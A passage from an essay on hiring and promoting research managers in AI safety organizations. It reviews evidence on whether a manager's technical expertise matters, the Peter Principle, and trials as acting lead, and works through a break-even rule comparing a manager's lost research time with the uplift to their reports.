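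Studies of scientists are the closest to this job, and they disagree. *Leading creative people* (Mumford, Scott and colleagues, 2002) reviewed research on the leadership of creative work. It concluded that such leaders need technical and creative problem-solving skills, according to the summary in *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (Goodall, 2012). Creative tasks start out poorly defined, so someone has to structure them, and people take more notice of a leader who understands the work. Mumford and colleagues also concluded that only people who share a creative worker's skills can properly evaluate the worker or their ideas.

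The earliest study in their review, by Andrews and Farris in 1967, found that a leader's technical ability was the best predictor of scientists' creative performance, ahead of the leader's skill at motivating people, the relationships within the group and the freedom staff had. Barnowe found the same in a similar study in 1975.

Cordero, Farris and DiTomaso (2004), in *Supervisors in R & D laboratories*, studied 2,172 technical professionals and reached a different conclusion. Those whose supervisors had better technical skills found their work environment more stimulating, but the supervisors' people skills and administrative skills mattered more. People in more stimulating environments also performed better and were more satisfied. In an earlier paper, *The technical supervisor as captain and catalyst*, also about 2,172 technical professionals, Cordero and colleagues reported that technical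 skills helped only marginally when supervisors tried to improve performance directly.

Perhaps the studies disagree because creative performance depends heavily on someone choosing a good problem, while a stimulating workplace depends more on how people treat each other. If so, the older studies are a better guide to managers who set the research direction, and the newer one to managers who share the job with a research lead.

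### Whether staff prefer a boss who could do their job

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) tested whether people are happier at work when their boss is competent. In a British survey from 2000, about 1,600 workers rated their job satisfaction on a seven-point scale. They also rated, on a four-point scale, how true it was that their supervisor could do the worker's job and knew his or her own job well.

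When Artz and colleagues looked at these ratings separately, each extra point for being able to do the worker's job went with 0.13 points more satisfaction, and each extra point for knowing the supervisor's own job went with 0.31 points more. When they put both ratings into the same equation, the first figure fell to 0.055 and the second only to 0.28. The gap in satisfaction between the lowest and highest ratings was then about 0.17 points for being able to do the worker's job and 0.84 points for knowing the supervisor's own. Workers seem to care about whether their supervisor could do their job, but much more about whether the supervisor is good at supervising.

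Artz and colleagues also used American surveys from between 1979 and 1988 that followed young workers over several years. Among people who stayed in the same job and workplace, job satisfaction rose by 0.12 points on a four-point scale for each point that their rating of their supervisor's competence rose. Because this compares people with themselves, the result can't be explained by naturally cheerful people rating everything highly, though a temporary good mood could still raise both ratings.

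The American question covered only whether the supervisor was competent at the job. For a research manager, that could mean either running useful meetings or understanding the experiments. The workers also came from all kinds of occupations, and satisfied researchers are not necessarily productive. The results are more useful to an employer that wants to keep its researchers than to one that wants them to choose better projects.

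### Whether better researchers lead better research

Studies of universities measure research output directly. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities*, Goodall (2009) studied 157 leaders of 55 British universities. Goodall compared how often other academics had cited each leader's work, adjusted for discipline, with the number of departments at the leader's university that national assessments rated excellent in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

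Universities whose leaders scored ten points higher in the early 1990s gained about 2.4 more excellent departments by 2001. Leaders' scores averaged 13.6 at the five universities that improved most and 3.1 at the five that improved least. But leaders' scores in 1996 did not significantly predict improvement over the next five years, and Goodall suspects that leaders need longer than that to change a university. Goodall also found no significant evidence that universities already successful in 1992 had gone on to hire more highly cited leaders by 2001.

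A head of department works more closely with researchers. In *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (2015), Goodall, McDowell and Singell followed 169 heads of economics departments at 58 American universities. They measured a department's output as its share of the articles in 11 leading journals. When a new head's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's output later rose by half a standard deviation more. The benefit diminished as citations increased, and the number of papers the head had published did not predict later output.

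These results apply best to research managers who choose the research direction and the people, such as AISI's workstream leads, because university leaders have far more power over appointments and budgets than most research managers. Heads of department are also academics, so the American study compares highly cited researchers with less cited ones. It cannot show how a good manager who had never done research would have performed.

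In a 2012 paper, Goodall found that American hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on an 80-point quality scale than those run by professional managers. But Goodall compared the hospitals at a single point in time, so the gap may exist because the best hospitals found it easier to attract doctors to run them.

Research expertise does not replace good management. Goodall, McDowell and Singell cite a study in which McCormack, Propper and Smith interviewed 248 heads of department at British universities about their management practices. Departments with better practices performed better in both research and teaching, at both research-focused and teaching-focused universities.

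### What Google learned about its managers

Google's Project Oxygen could be read as evidence that technical skill hardly matters in a manager. According to Garvin's *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013), the project began in 2009 to find out whether managers made any difference. Google's researchers used staff surveys and performance reviews to compare the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of managers. Fewer people left the teams of high-scoring managers, and those who stayed were happier with their work.

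To find out what the good managers did differently, the researchers interviewed managers from both groups without knowing which group each was in, and read thousands of comments from staff. They identified eight behaviours, which ABA Journal's *Google Statisticians Study Performance Reviews for Good Manager Skills* reports were ranked by importance. Being a good coach came first, followed by giving people freedom rather than micromanaging them. Having the technical skills to advise the team came last.

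However, The New York Times' *Google's Quest to Build a Better Boss* (2011) reported that Google had chosen its managers for their technical expertise. If nearly every manager has enough of a skill, it cannot explain why some are better than others. The skill can still be necessary, just as driving instructors need a driving licence even though having one does not distinguish the good instructors.

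Technical skills also remain on Google's list of ten behaviours, which replaced the original eight (*Following the data*, 2025). Project Oxygen covered managers in sales and administration as well as engineering, and Google measured their quality by ratings, not by what their teams produced. In another guide, *Identify what makes a great manager*, Google warns that its findings may not apply to other organizations.

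An AI safety organization can still use Google's result when choosing among its own researchers. If all of them know enough to advise the team, it should promote the best coach rather than the best researcher. The result is a poor argument for hiring a manager who knows nothing about research, because Google had few such managers to study.

### Setting the requirement for a vacancy

A workable rule is to require enough expertise for the hardest research judgement the manager must make without a reliable second opinion.

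To judge how much expertise the post requires, the employer can list the research decisions the manager will make in the first year, noting who would notice a mistake and how soon. If a research lead reviews every new project within two weeks, the team loses at most two weeks to a manager's bad judgement. But the manager has to be able to make a decision well from the start if nobody would notice a mistake until the team had spent six months on the project. A second opinion is only reliable if the person giving it has time to look properly. A mentor who meets a fellow for half an hour a month and never looks at the experiments offers little protection against mistakes.

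The research manager at the Center for AI Safety has to diagnose failing experiments and propose new ones, so the rule supports the center's preference for a strong researcher. A line manager who works with an active research lead needs enough technical knowledge to follow the team's discussions and question the lead's opinion of a researcher. A fellowship research manager with attentive mentors could do the job with research experience from another field and a willingness to learn about AI safety.

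CLR's post requires more expertise than its limited authority suggests. CLR's affiliates can ignore bad advice, but they have no mentors, so the research manager may be the only person who regularly questions their plans and can point out a bad project.

Every research manager needs to know enough to recognize when to ask for help. A reasonable minimum is being able to read one of the team's recent papers, explain why the team did the work and name a result that would have changed the paper's conclusion. If several candidates meet the requirement for the vacancy, the employer should choose the best manager.

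If no good manager has the research expertise the post requires, the employer can change the job, for example by asking a senior researcher to review the riskiest projects every two weeks. This takes some of the senior researcher's time, but probably less than managing the whole team would. Employers should not require candidates to know the names of organizations, the field's vocabulary or the customs of authorship, because a new manager can learn them in the first month.

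## Promoting a researcher

When a job needs a lot of research expertise, the most likely candidates often already work on the team. An employer can promote one of them in a week and has usually watched them work for months or years. But that work was research, and a good researcher may be a poor manager.

### How promotion happens

Few of the promotions that people in AI safety have described began with a plan to develop a manager. Usually, a researcher took over after a lead left, a team grew too large, or an outside search found nobody.

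Growth is the easiest cause to predict. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff tend to want amplifiers most. But when yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed technical safety organizations for MATS in 2024, those with fewer than ten staff most wanted researchers who could run experiments, followed by machine learning engineers. An organization that has hired this way will have only researchers and engineers to promote when it needs a manager.

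A growing team may also split, and each part needs a lead. Geoffrey Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that AISI started one team to work on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use) and later divided it into several.

Researchers sometimes become managers gradually. A fellow on a London training programme helped with a grant application, took on more work as it came up, and eventually led the team of eight that the grant made possible. The team later advertised for a programme manager to help run it.

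Organizations also promote from within because they can't find the right person elsewhere. In its career review, 80,000 Hours reported that many AI safety organizations train early-career employees for senior posts because experienced professionals who deeply understand the organization's thinking are hard to hire. The review is mainly about operations and strategy posts and doesn't report how the promoted staff did.

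### Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has given the fullest public account of a promotion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he ended up in charge "by accident".

Nanda had no doctorate, but he had done three internships in AI safety and had been about the fourth person to join Anthropic's interpretability team. He then joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual contributor. A few months later his team's lead unexpectedly decided to step down, and Nanda gradually took over. He didn't know whether it would go well but thought the risk was small, because if it went badly, he would step down and the team would choose someone else.

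At the time of the interview, Nanda was 26, led about eight people and thought the job had gone "reasonably well". Nanda enjoys managing, which many researchers do only grudgingly, and expects to achieve much more by improving the work of 10 or 20 other researchers than by working alone.

Nanda's work with MATS fellows shows how a manager can use research expertise in very little time. Nanda takes on about eight fellows every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. The fellows spend most of their time writing code, which Nanda often doesn't read. Nanda helps them decide what to work on and which experiments are worth running. They would struggle to make these decisions as well on their own. One former fellow, Arthur Conmy, now runs a DeepMind team that develops interpretability tools for the company's products.

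The account is encouraging, but it is Nanda's own assessment, and podcast hosts seldom invite people to discuss failed promotions. Nanda also credits luck. Interpretability was a tiny field when Nanda entered it, and people in a small, fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced researchers within a few years. DeepMind was also lucky that it had just hired a researcher who liked managing when it lost a lead at short notice.

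### Promotion out of duty

One participant in the 2026 interviews about generalists reported that some researchers take on management out of duty, not because the job suits them. Another participant described a similar problem in operations, where people without an operations background approached decisions as researchers would, and colleagues had to correct some of their work and give them more training.

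These reports come from individual organizations, and nobody seems to have counted how often researchers become managers out of duty to their team. A researcher who does so may turn out to be a good manager, but the same sense of duty may keep them in the job long after they and the team would be better off with someone else in it. Before promoting a researcher, an employer could ask whether they would still want the job if a good outside candidate were available. If not, the employer should treat the appointment as temporary and keep looking.

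### What a promoted researcher brings

Research taste is the hardest thing for an outside hire to learn, because researchers find out slowly whether their judgement was good. Nanda pointed out that a programmer often knows within minutes or hours whether code works. A researcher may need days or weeks to find out whether an experiment was well designed, and months to find out whether the project was a good idea. Someone who has spent three years on a team has seen the results of perhaps a dozen such decisions, and a newcomer can't get the same experience from a month of reading.

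The employer also knows more about a researcher's judgement than it could learn from interviews. 80,000 Hours describes hiring from outside as a "chicken and egg" problem, because recruiters want evidence that a candidate makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make such decisions. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy, such as how to budget if advanced AI may be only a few years away. A promoted researcher has probably argued about such questions with those leaders many times.

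Trust is another advantage. Researchers are more likely to accept that a project isn't working when they hear it from someone whose work they respect. In a large company, the manager also needs the trust of people outside the team. Nanda thinks safety researchers at AI companies can have a lot of influence if senior decision-makers see them as neutral technical advisers who know their subject and don't exaggerate risks. A researcher may have built that reputation before the promotion, while an outside hire would still have to build it.

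These advantages matter most when the manager chooses the research direction. If a research lead chooses it instead, the team already has someone with research taste and a reputation, so it gains less by promoting a researcher to manager.

### The Peter Principle

The main argument against promotion is that research ability may not predict management ability well. The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, is the idea that "every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence", because organizations keep promoting people who are good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at.

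Suppose a team has five researchers whose research ability has nothing to do with how well they would manage. The best researcher is then no more likely than the others to be a good manager, but the team loses more research by promoting them. Choosing one of the five at random would produce an equally good manager on average and usually lose less research. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2009) simulated promotions in a pyramid-shaped organization. When ability at one level did not carry over to the next, promoting the best people quickly made the organization less efficient. Promoting at random, or alternating between the best and the worst, worked better. When ability did carry over, promoting the best worked well.

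*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) investigates whether ability carries over in real workplaces, which the simulation can't show. It uses records from a company whose software calculates sales commissions. The records cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies between 2005 and 2011. In that time, 1,553 of the workers became managers.

Workers who sold more were more likely to be promoted. The average chance of promotion was 0.23% a month, and it was about 32% higher for someone who sold twice as much as a comparable colleague. Being the top seller on a team added another 0.66 percentage points, nearly three times the average chance.

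To measure how good the managers were, Benson and colleagues looked at how salespeople's results changed when they moved from one manager to another. In simplified form, their equation was:

log(sales) = worker + manager + company and month + experience + chance

The worker term accounts for some people selling more under any manager, so managers get no credit for inheriting a strong team. The company and month term removes the effect of good and bad periods that affect everyone. The manager term is the part of the result that Benson and colleagues attributed to the manager.

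When one manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, the better seller's subordinates each sold about 6% less. For a typical team of five, this loss equaled almost a third of one person's sales. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be close to zero. Sales before promotion also explained less than 2% of the measured differences between managers, so a top seller could still manage well.

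A second comparison gives stronger evidence. Benson and colleagues looked at people who were promoted in months when their company was promoting a lot of workers, and who would probably have missed out in a quieter month. When these borderline managers came from the top third of sellers, their subordinates sold about 40% less than they would have under an average manager. When they came from the bottom third, their subordinates sold about 85% more. Both figures are rough, but a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0035). If companies had cared only about choosing good managers, the two groups should have been about equally good, so companies seem to have accepted weaker managers when the candidate was a star seller.

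Benson and colleagues also considered whether the top sellers had been lucky before their promotion. Luck could explain why a person's results fell afterwards, but not why the best sellers made worse managers than weaker sellers did. The pattern also held among people who went on to manage a different team, so a lucky year for the whole team did not cause it. The top sellers did not make up for their subordinates' lower sales by selling more themselves, keeping staff longer or recruiting faster.

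The study also found a better sign of management ability, though the evidence for it is weaker. Workers who shared credit for sales with more colleagues were less likely to be promoted, but those who were promoted tended to be better managers. When Benson and colleagues repeated this comparison among borderline cases, the difference was still sizeable but no longer statistically significant.

### Why companies promote this way

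Benson and colleagues estimated that subordinates' sales would have been about 30% higher if companies had always promoted the team member likely to manage best. Even choosing at random among the teammates the companies passed over would have produced slightly better managers.

But they warned that the companies were not necessarily making a mistake, because the estimate leaves out how promotions affect other employees. Salespeople may work harder if the best of them can expect to become managers, and a rule based on sales is hard to manipulate and looks fair. If companies rewarded collaboration instead, salespeople could share credit with people who had done nothing. Researchers could do the same by adding each other's names to papers.

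Passing over a top performer can also hurt the organization. Benson and colleagues compared workers with similar sales and the same rank in their team. Those who had outsold the promoted colleague were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the company a year later. Those who stayed sold less for about three months and then recovered.

Companies also seemed to know that promoting people for their sales could mean getting worse managers. Those with larger teams, where a bad manager does more harm, gave less weight to sales when choosing managers. So did companies that paid more of their salespeople's income as commission and bonuses, probably because they relied less on promotion as a reward.

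### Whether research is different from sales

Benson and colleagues expected the same problem wherever a promotion calls for new skills, for example in science, engineering and academia. From experience, Nanda also considers managing a very different skill from research, and said that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or because being good at research doesn't make them patient.

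Yet more of a researcher's skill than a salesperson's probably carries over to management. Sales managers assign territories, set targets and coach, and rarely sell anything themselves, but a research manager who chooses the direction still has to judge experiments every week. The study of American economics departments also found the opposite of the sales result, though only for heads' citations, not for how many papers they had published. This suggests that employers should look for researchers who choose good problems, not those who produce the most.

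A manager who shares the work with a research lead is more like a sales manager. The job is mostly planning, appraising staff, recruiting and settling disputes, and being the best researcher on the team helps little with these tasks. The Peter Principle is therefore a more serious worry for a post like Anthropic's than for one like AISI's workstream lead.

Research performance is also much harder to measure than sales. A salesperson's results come in every month, while a researcher may become well known for one paper that depended partly on luck. An employer that promotes whoever wrote its best recent paper may not be choosing the best researcher or the best manager.

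However, AI safety organizations have less reason than sales companies to use promotion as a reward. Many of their researchers don't want to manage, so they are unlikely to resign because a colleague got the job. The employer is therefore freer to choose whoever would manage best. It should still ask who wanted the post and explain the decision to them, because losing even one researcher would hurt a team of eight.

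In research, the closest equivalent to sharing credit for a sale is helping with other people's work. An employer can ask who colleagues go to when they are stuck, whose comments improve a draft, and how the fellows or interns a researcher has supervised got on. Nanda advises people thinking of joining a team to ask its members privately what the supervisor is like. An employer could ask the same question of people the candidate has mentored. If the candidate knows enough for the job, the employer should give those answers more weight than the candidate's publications.

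### A senior track without reports

If management is the only way to earn more or have more say, researchers will apply for it whether or not they want to manage. Many technology companies try to avoid this with a "dual ladder", which lets individual contributors reach the same grades and pay as managers without direct reports. Anthropic's split between research lead and manager uses the same idea, since the lead can guide a team's research without managing anyone.

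No AI safety organization seems to have published evidence on whether a dual ladder gives it better managers. The sales study offers indirect support for the idea, because companies that paid more for individual performance relied less on sales when choosing managers. But pay alone may not be enough, since salespeople already earn a lot from commission compared with most workers, and their employers still promoted star sellers who managed badly. Benson and colleagues suggest that people also value the status of a manager's title and how it looks on a résumé.

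A senior researcher therefore needs influence as well as a higher salary. If only managers attend the meetings that decide research priorities and computing budgets, ambitious researchers will still want to become managers. Nanda's account suggests that a researcher can have this influence without managing anyone, by becoming an expert whom decision-makers consult. But giving advice also takes a lot of time away from research.

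A small nonprofit can promise that its best researcher may earn as much as their manager, without setting up a formal career ladder. The promise costs nothing until somebody qualifies, and it lets a researcher turn down a management post without giving up higher pay.

### A trial as acting lead

An employer can also make a researcher acting lead for a fixed term before either side commits to the change. Nanda had an informal version of this trial, taking over gradually and expecting to step down if it went badly. A formal trial adds an end date and agreed criteria for success.

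Three months is probably long enough to see whether the acting lead holds useful meetings, gives honest feedback and notices when somebody is struggling. It is too short to judge their choice of projects, which Nanda estimates can take months to prove good or bad. Six months is a sensible minimum if the lead will set the research direction, but three may be enough if the job is mostly managing people.

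During the trial, the acting lead needs the authority to change priorities and stop projects. Without it, even a good manager will look ineffective. It also makes sense to start with two or three direct reports, so that fewer people are affected if the lead manages badly. In the sales study, the best sellers tended to be the worst managers, yet companies gave them slightly larger teams.

A trial can easily become permanent by default, for example when it ends during a busy month and nobody else is ready to lead. To prevent this, the employer should decide at the start who would take over if the trial failed. It should also ask the team for its views in private before the end date, because researchers may not want to criticize a colleague who could soon be appraising them.

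### A way back to research

Detailed public accounts of promotions that went badly are hard to find, probably because neither the manager nor the employer has much reason to publish one. Examples of people leaving leadership jobs are easier to find, but a departure doesn't show that anything had gone wrong.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, headed its alignment science team, according to Neowin's *One of OpenAI's co-founders departs; company president is taking an extended leave*. In August 2024, Schulman moved to Anthropic to focus on alignment and "return to hands-on technical work", Fortune (2024) reported. By February 2025, Schulman had left Anthropic for a startup founded by Mira Murati, according to Fortune (2025). Schulman did not say that managing had gone badly, and may have had other reasons to leave OpenAI. But when a lead returns to technical work at a competitor, the employer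 loses both a manager and a researcher.

Ajeya Cotra also went from leading a programme to a more hands-on job. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and later became a senior adviser there. Cotra then joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how advanced AI could escape human control. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* gives the job title as "Technical Staff". A title like that probably makes the move easier, since it doesn't indicate a step down.

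Irving's work at AISI became broader over about two years. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice concerned safety cases. Later, 20% concerned alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Irving greatly enjoyed the variety, so broader responsibilities aren't necessarily a sacrifice for a researcher. Irving now plans to leave, for family reasons, and start a nonprofit that will concentrate on alignment.

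None of these three went back to research at the organization where they had been a leader. An employer that wants to keep a promoted researcher should agree with them on a way back to research before the promotion, while both sides are still hopeful. They should settle when to review the arrangement, what the researcher would be paid after returning, and who would then manage the team. The researcher should also be guaranteed some time to start a new project, because the old one may have ended or passed to somebody else. If every new lead gets the same terms, going back to research won't look like an admission of failure.

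Researchers should ask for this agreement even if they expect to enjoy managing. Nanda advises accepting opportunities that seem frightening as long as the downside is low, and a written agreement that they can return to research keeps it low. If the employer says there is no time to arrange one, the researcher should ask how long the employer has been looking for someone else.

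## Counting the research time a new manager gives up

A researcher who becomes a manager spends less of the week on research. The promotion is worthwhile only if the rest of the team gains more than the organization loses from that reduction, and an employer can roughly estimate both before deciding.

### Hours per researcher

Cameron Holmes's *About my Job* gives the clearest figures for a fellowship research manager: about 30 minutes a week meeting with each fellow and about 60 on follow-up, which includes commenting on drafts, preparing notes for the mentor and helping with job and grant applications. Six fellows would take nine hours, or 22.5% of a 40-hour week. At GovAI, where a research manager looks after around 15 fellows, the same time per fellow would add up to about 22.5 hours.

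A researcher who took a job like Holmes's would give up far more than nine hours of research. Holmes eventually spent less than half the week on direct research management, because the job also involved managing other research managers, planning events and looking for office space. The 22.5% figure applies only to someone who supports six people and spends the rest of their time on their own research.

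A line manager who directs the research also does a mentor's work. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow, and an average of three. Adding two hours to Holmes's hour and a half gives 3.5 hours per person, so managing six people would take 21 hours, or about half the week. Using the average instead gives 27 hours. Both totals may be a little high, because an hour that a mentor spends with two fellows together is counted once for each fellow.

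Figures for American managers in all industries are similar. Harter reports in *Span of Control*, a Gallup article, that 97% of managers also do some individual contributor work, which takes up a median of 40% of their time. That leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. The median team has five or six people, so a manager has four to five hours per person, including time spent on budgets and meetings with senior staff. Managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work tend to have small teams, and nearly half manage fewer than five people. They are also less engaged, especially if they have many reports. A new lead who hopes to spend most of the week on research should probably start with three or four direct reports.

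The best-known figures on academics who run research groups mostly measure paperwork, so they are less useful for comparison than they might seem. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which American universities and federal agencies work together to reduce the burden of research grants, surveys the lead researchers on federally funded projects. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, analysed answers from 13,453 of them. On average, they spent 42% of their time on these projects meeting requirements and 58% on active research. By 2018 the share for requirements had risen to 44%, or about 12 hours a week, according to Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*. The US National Academies used this figure to argue for simpler rules, according to Licitra, in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*.

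The 42% figure overstates the time spent managing people, because more than half of it went on writing proposals and reports. Managing staff was grouped with buying equipment, supervising budgets and complying with regulations, and together these tasks took up 13.6% of the time on federal projects. Those projects accounted for roughly 36% of respondents' working time, so the whole group of tasks took about 5% of the week, or two hours out of 40. The response rate was only 26%, and the people with the most paperwork may have been the most eager to reply.

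Tenured and tenure-track academics at Iowa State University reported working 54.8 hours a week, according to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019). They spent 21.6 of those hours on their research and creative work and 8.8 on mentoring students' research, advising students and developing courses. The survey has no separate figure for time spent supervising other people's research. It could be less than 8.8 hours, since that figure includes course development, or more, since some of the 21.6 hours presumably went on projects run with students.

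A reasonable first guess is therefore that a line manager with six reports gives up half the week, and that someone who supports six people while somebody else directs their research gives up closer to a quarter.

### Costs that hours miss

The hours a manager has left for research may be less productive than before. Writing code or working out why an experiment failed takes long stretches of concentration. A manager who works from nine to five and has half-hour meetings at 10:00, 13:30 and 15:30 spends only an hour and a half in meetings, but has just one gap longer than 90 minutes, with lunch in the middle. Moving all three meetings to the afternoon would free the morning. Follow-up work is harder to group. Holmes calls it "lumpy", and a fellow with a Friday deadline needs comments by Thursday, whatever the manager had planned.

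Nobody seems to have measured how much these interruptions reduce a research manager's output. An employer can still allow for them by estimating lost output instead of lost hours. If a manager keeps 60% of their research hours but gets only 80% as much done in each hour, they lose 52% of their output (1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52).

Research can also lose value when it takes longer. A three-month project takes six months if the researcher can only work on it half time. By then another team may have published the result, or newer models may have made the question less interesting. Someone promoted halfway through a promising project loses the most, so letting them finish first is worthwhile if the team can wait a month or two.

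Technical skill fades more slowly but may be harder to get back. *Journey of X-ray astronomy* (2024), an account of the field in India that includes career advice, says a person can have either management or science as a profession and, at best, the other as a hobby. According to the account, a scientist who manages as a hobby for a few years can go back to science, but returning is extremely difficult for one who has kept up science only as a hobby. This is an opinion, and AI safety may be different. Its tools change quickly, so a manager's knowledge becomes outdated sooner, but researchers who never left also have to keep learning new ones. Running one small experiment a month would at least keep a manager familiar with the tools, and a fixed term, such as a three-month contract, limits how much skill they can lose.

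### A break-even rule

A simple rule puts the gain and the loss in the same units. It counts the output of a typical report, without the manager's help, as 1, and uses four numbers:

- *n* is how many reports the manager has.
- *u* is the uplift, the extra output each report achieves because of the manager, as a share of what they would have done without one.
- *s* is the share of their own research output that the manager gives up.
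- *k* is the value of the manager's full-time research, as a multiple of a typical report's.

The team gains *n* × *u* and loses *s* × *k*, so managing pays when:

*n* × *u* > *s* × *k*

Dividing by *s* shows that the highest value of *k* at which managing is worthwhile is *n* × *u* / *s*. A researcher whose work is worth more than that should keep doing research.

The only published estimates of uplift in AI safety seem to come from training programmes. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reported that fellows on average thought research management helped them get 18% more done. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would add slightly more than the output of one average fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the fellows' estimates can be taken at face value.

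If a manager gives up 22.5% of their research to support six people, the limit on *k* is 1.08 / 0.225 = 4.8. If they give up half, the limit is 2.16. An employer could then promote someone whose research is worth twice as much as a typical direct report's and still gain slightly more research than it lost. The table also covers the cases where the true uplift is half as large and where the manager gives up research altogether.

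| Uplift per report | Gain from six reports | Limit on *k* at *s* = 0.225 | Limit on *k* at *s* = 0.5 | Limit on *k* at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.08 | 4.8 | 2.16 | 1.08 |
| 9% | 0.54 | 2.4 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 6% | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Halving the uplift lowers the half-time limit to 1.08, so promotion would be worthwhile only if the candidate were no more than slightly better at research than the people they would manage. Broken-up days also lower the limit. If a manager keeps 77.5% of their research hours but gets only 80% as much done in each, *s* is 0.38 instead of 0.225, and the limit at 18% uplift falls from 4.8 to about 2.8.

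Employers will probably find *k* harder to estimate than hours. One way to estimate it is to ask how many typical team members would have to leave to equal the loss of this researcher. If the answer is two, *k* is about 2. Several people should answer separately, because a founder may overrate the researcher whose interests are closest to their own.

Team size matters less than you might expect from the rule. If each report takes an hour and a half, doubling the team doubles both the gain and the time spent managing, so the limit is 4.8 whether there are three reports or twelve. Larger teams have an advantage mainly because some duties, such as planning the budget, take almost as long for three people as for twelve. Even so, a manager who gave up research altogether to help 10 to 20 others would add the output of 1.8 to 3.6 researchers at 18% uplift. The range of 10 to 20 comes from Neel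 Nanda, who mentioned it to 80,000 Hours when explaining why managing has more impact.

The employer can also reduce *s* by taking administrative work off the manager. Respondents to the faculty survey thought good administrative help would give them four or five more hours a week for research. If that help saved a half-time manager four hours of a 40-hour week, *s* would fall to 0.4 and the limit on *k* would rise from 2.16 to 2.7. A small AI safety nonprofit may have less paperwork than a university laboratory, so the saving could be smaller.

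### Promotion compared with an outside hire

These limits apply only if the alternative is to have no manager. If a good outside hire is available, promoting a researcher has to be better than hiring that person, and the team loses no research by hiring from outside. MATS lost none when it recruited Holmes, a former product manager.

Suppose an outside hire would give each report a 12% uplift, though nobody has measured the actual figure. The promoted researcher's advantage is then 6 percentage points per report, or 0.36 in total (the last row of the table). At half time the limit on *k* is 0.72, so promotion would produce a net gain only if the person's research was worth less than 72% of a typical report's, and few employers would consider such a person for the job.

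The result depends heavily on the gap between the two uplifts. If a post needs so much research expertise that an outsider could provide only a 4% uplift, the advantage is 0.84 and the half-time limit is 1.68. There is a little evidence that research expertise matters even in fellowships. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors which skills their research managers could develop, 40% suggested more research experience.

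Promoting a manager can gain a team much more if it allows another hire. Suppose a team has the money for a seventh researcher but nobody to supervise one. Promoting a manager makes the hire possible, which adds one researcher's output plus the uplift, or 1.18. The total gain rises from 1.08 to 2.26, and the half-time limit on *k* rises from 2.16 to 4.52. If the seventh researcher needs as much of the manager's time as each of the others, *s* rises to about 0.58 and the limit falls to about 3.9, which is still high enough to justify promoting nearly anyone who would manage well.

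But this only works if a shortage of supervision is what stops the team from growing. Some of the organizations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 were in that position. In the winter of 2023–24, though, MATS itself couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so another research manager would not have let it take on more.

An outside hire could often supervise the seventh researcher too, in which case the extra output does not favour either route. It favours promotion if the outside search would take many months or if the seventh researcher needs technical supervision that an outsider couldn't provide. It also favours promotion if money is short, because a promoted researcher is already on the payroll, while an outside hire's salary might use up the money for the seventh researcher. Promotion would then give the team 2.26 − 0.5*k*, compared with 0.72 from the outside hire, so promotion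 gives more if *k* is below 3.08. The limit was 0.72 when the employer could afford both the outside hire and the seventh researcher. An employer should therefore work out what it can afford before comparing candidates.

### How reliable the 18% estimate is

Filan did not say which fellows the 18% came from, but Rocket and colleagues published the questions they put to the winter 2023–24 cohort. Those fellows estimated that research management had changed the amount they accomplished by an average of 14%, with a median of 10%. They also estimated that it had given them an average of 21 extra productive hours over the ten weeks, with a median of 10.

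The two answers don't match well. Ten 40-hour weeks are 400 hours, so 21 extra hours are about 5%, not 14%. With an uplift of 5%, six fellows together gain only 0.3, and the half-time limit on *k* is about 0.6. Both answers could be right if managers mostly helped fellows use their time better, for example by dropping a bad experiment. But Rocket and colleagues called the questions functionally similar, and some fellows may have guessed.

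Fellows' answers to a question about money support the higher figure. On average, they said they would have needed a $1,711 grant to be equally happy without their research management meetings. This is about 14% of what they would have received for ten 40-hour weeks at their stipend of $30 an hour. However, some fellows valued emotional support or career advice, which may not have produced any more research during the programme.

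All these figures are self-reported, and fellows can't know how much they would have done without a manager. They may also overrate a manager who has been kind to them. One fellow commented on Filan's article that their research manager had improved their productivity and future prospects by more than 100%. An answer of 100% adds as much to the total as five or six answers of 18%, so a few high answers can raise the average well above the typical experience. Fellows in the summer of 2023 reported gaining an average of 22 hours from an earlier coaching service at MATS, although those who used it had spent an average of only 3.4 hours in its meetings. The service may have been very efficient, or fellows may have overestimated its effect.

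*Do Managers Matter* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2020) provides better evidence because it measured output instead of relying on self-reports. It covered 42 public research laboratories in India, where new managers arrived at different times between 1994 and 2006. When the new manager was aligned with national research reforms, publications per scientist rose by 11% and citations by 22%, which is about the size of the effects MATS fellows reported. But these managers ran whole laboratories, and the study measured the effect of having a manager who supported the reforms, not the effect of having a manager at all. With an 11% uplift and six direct reports, the half-time limit on *k* would be 1.32.

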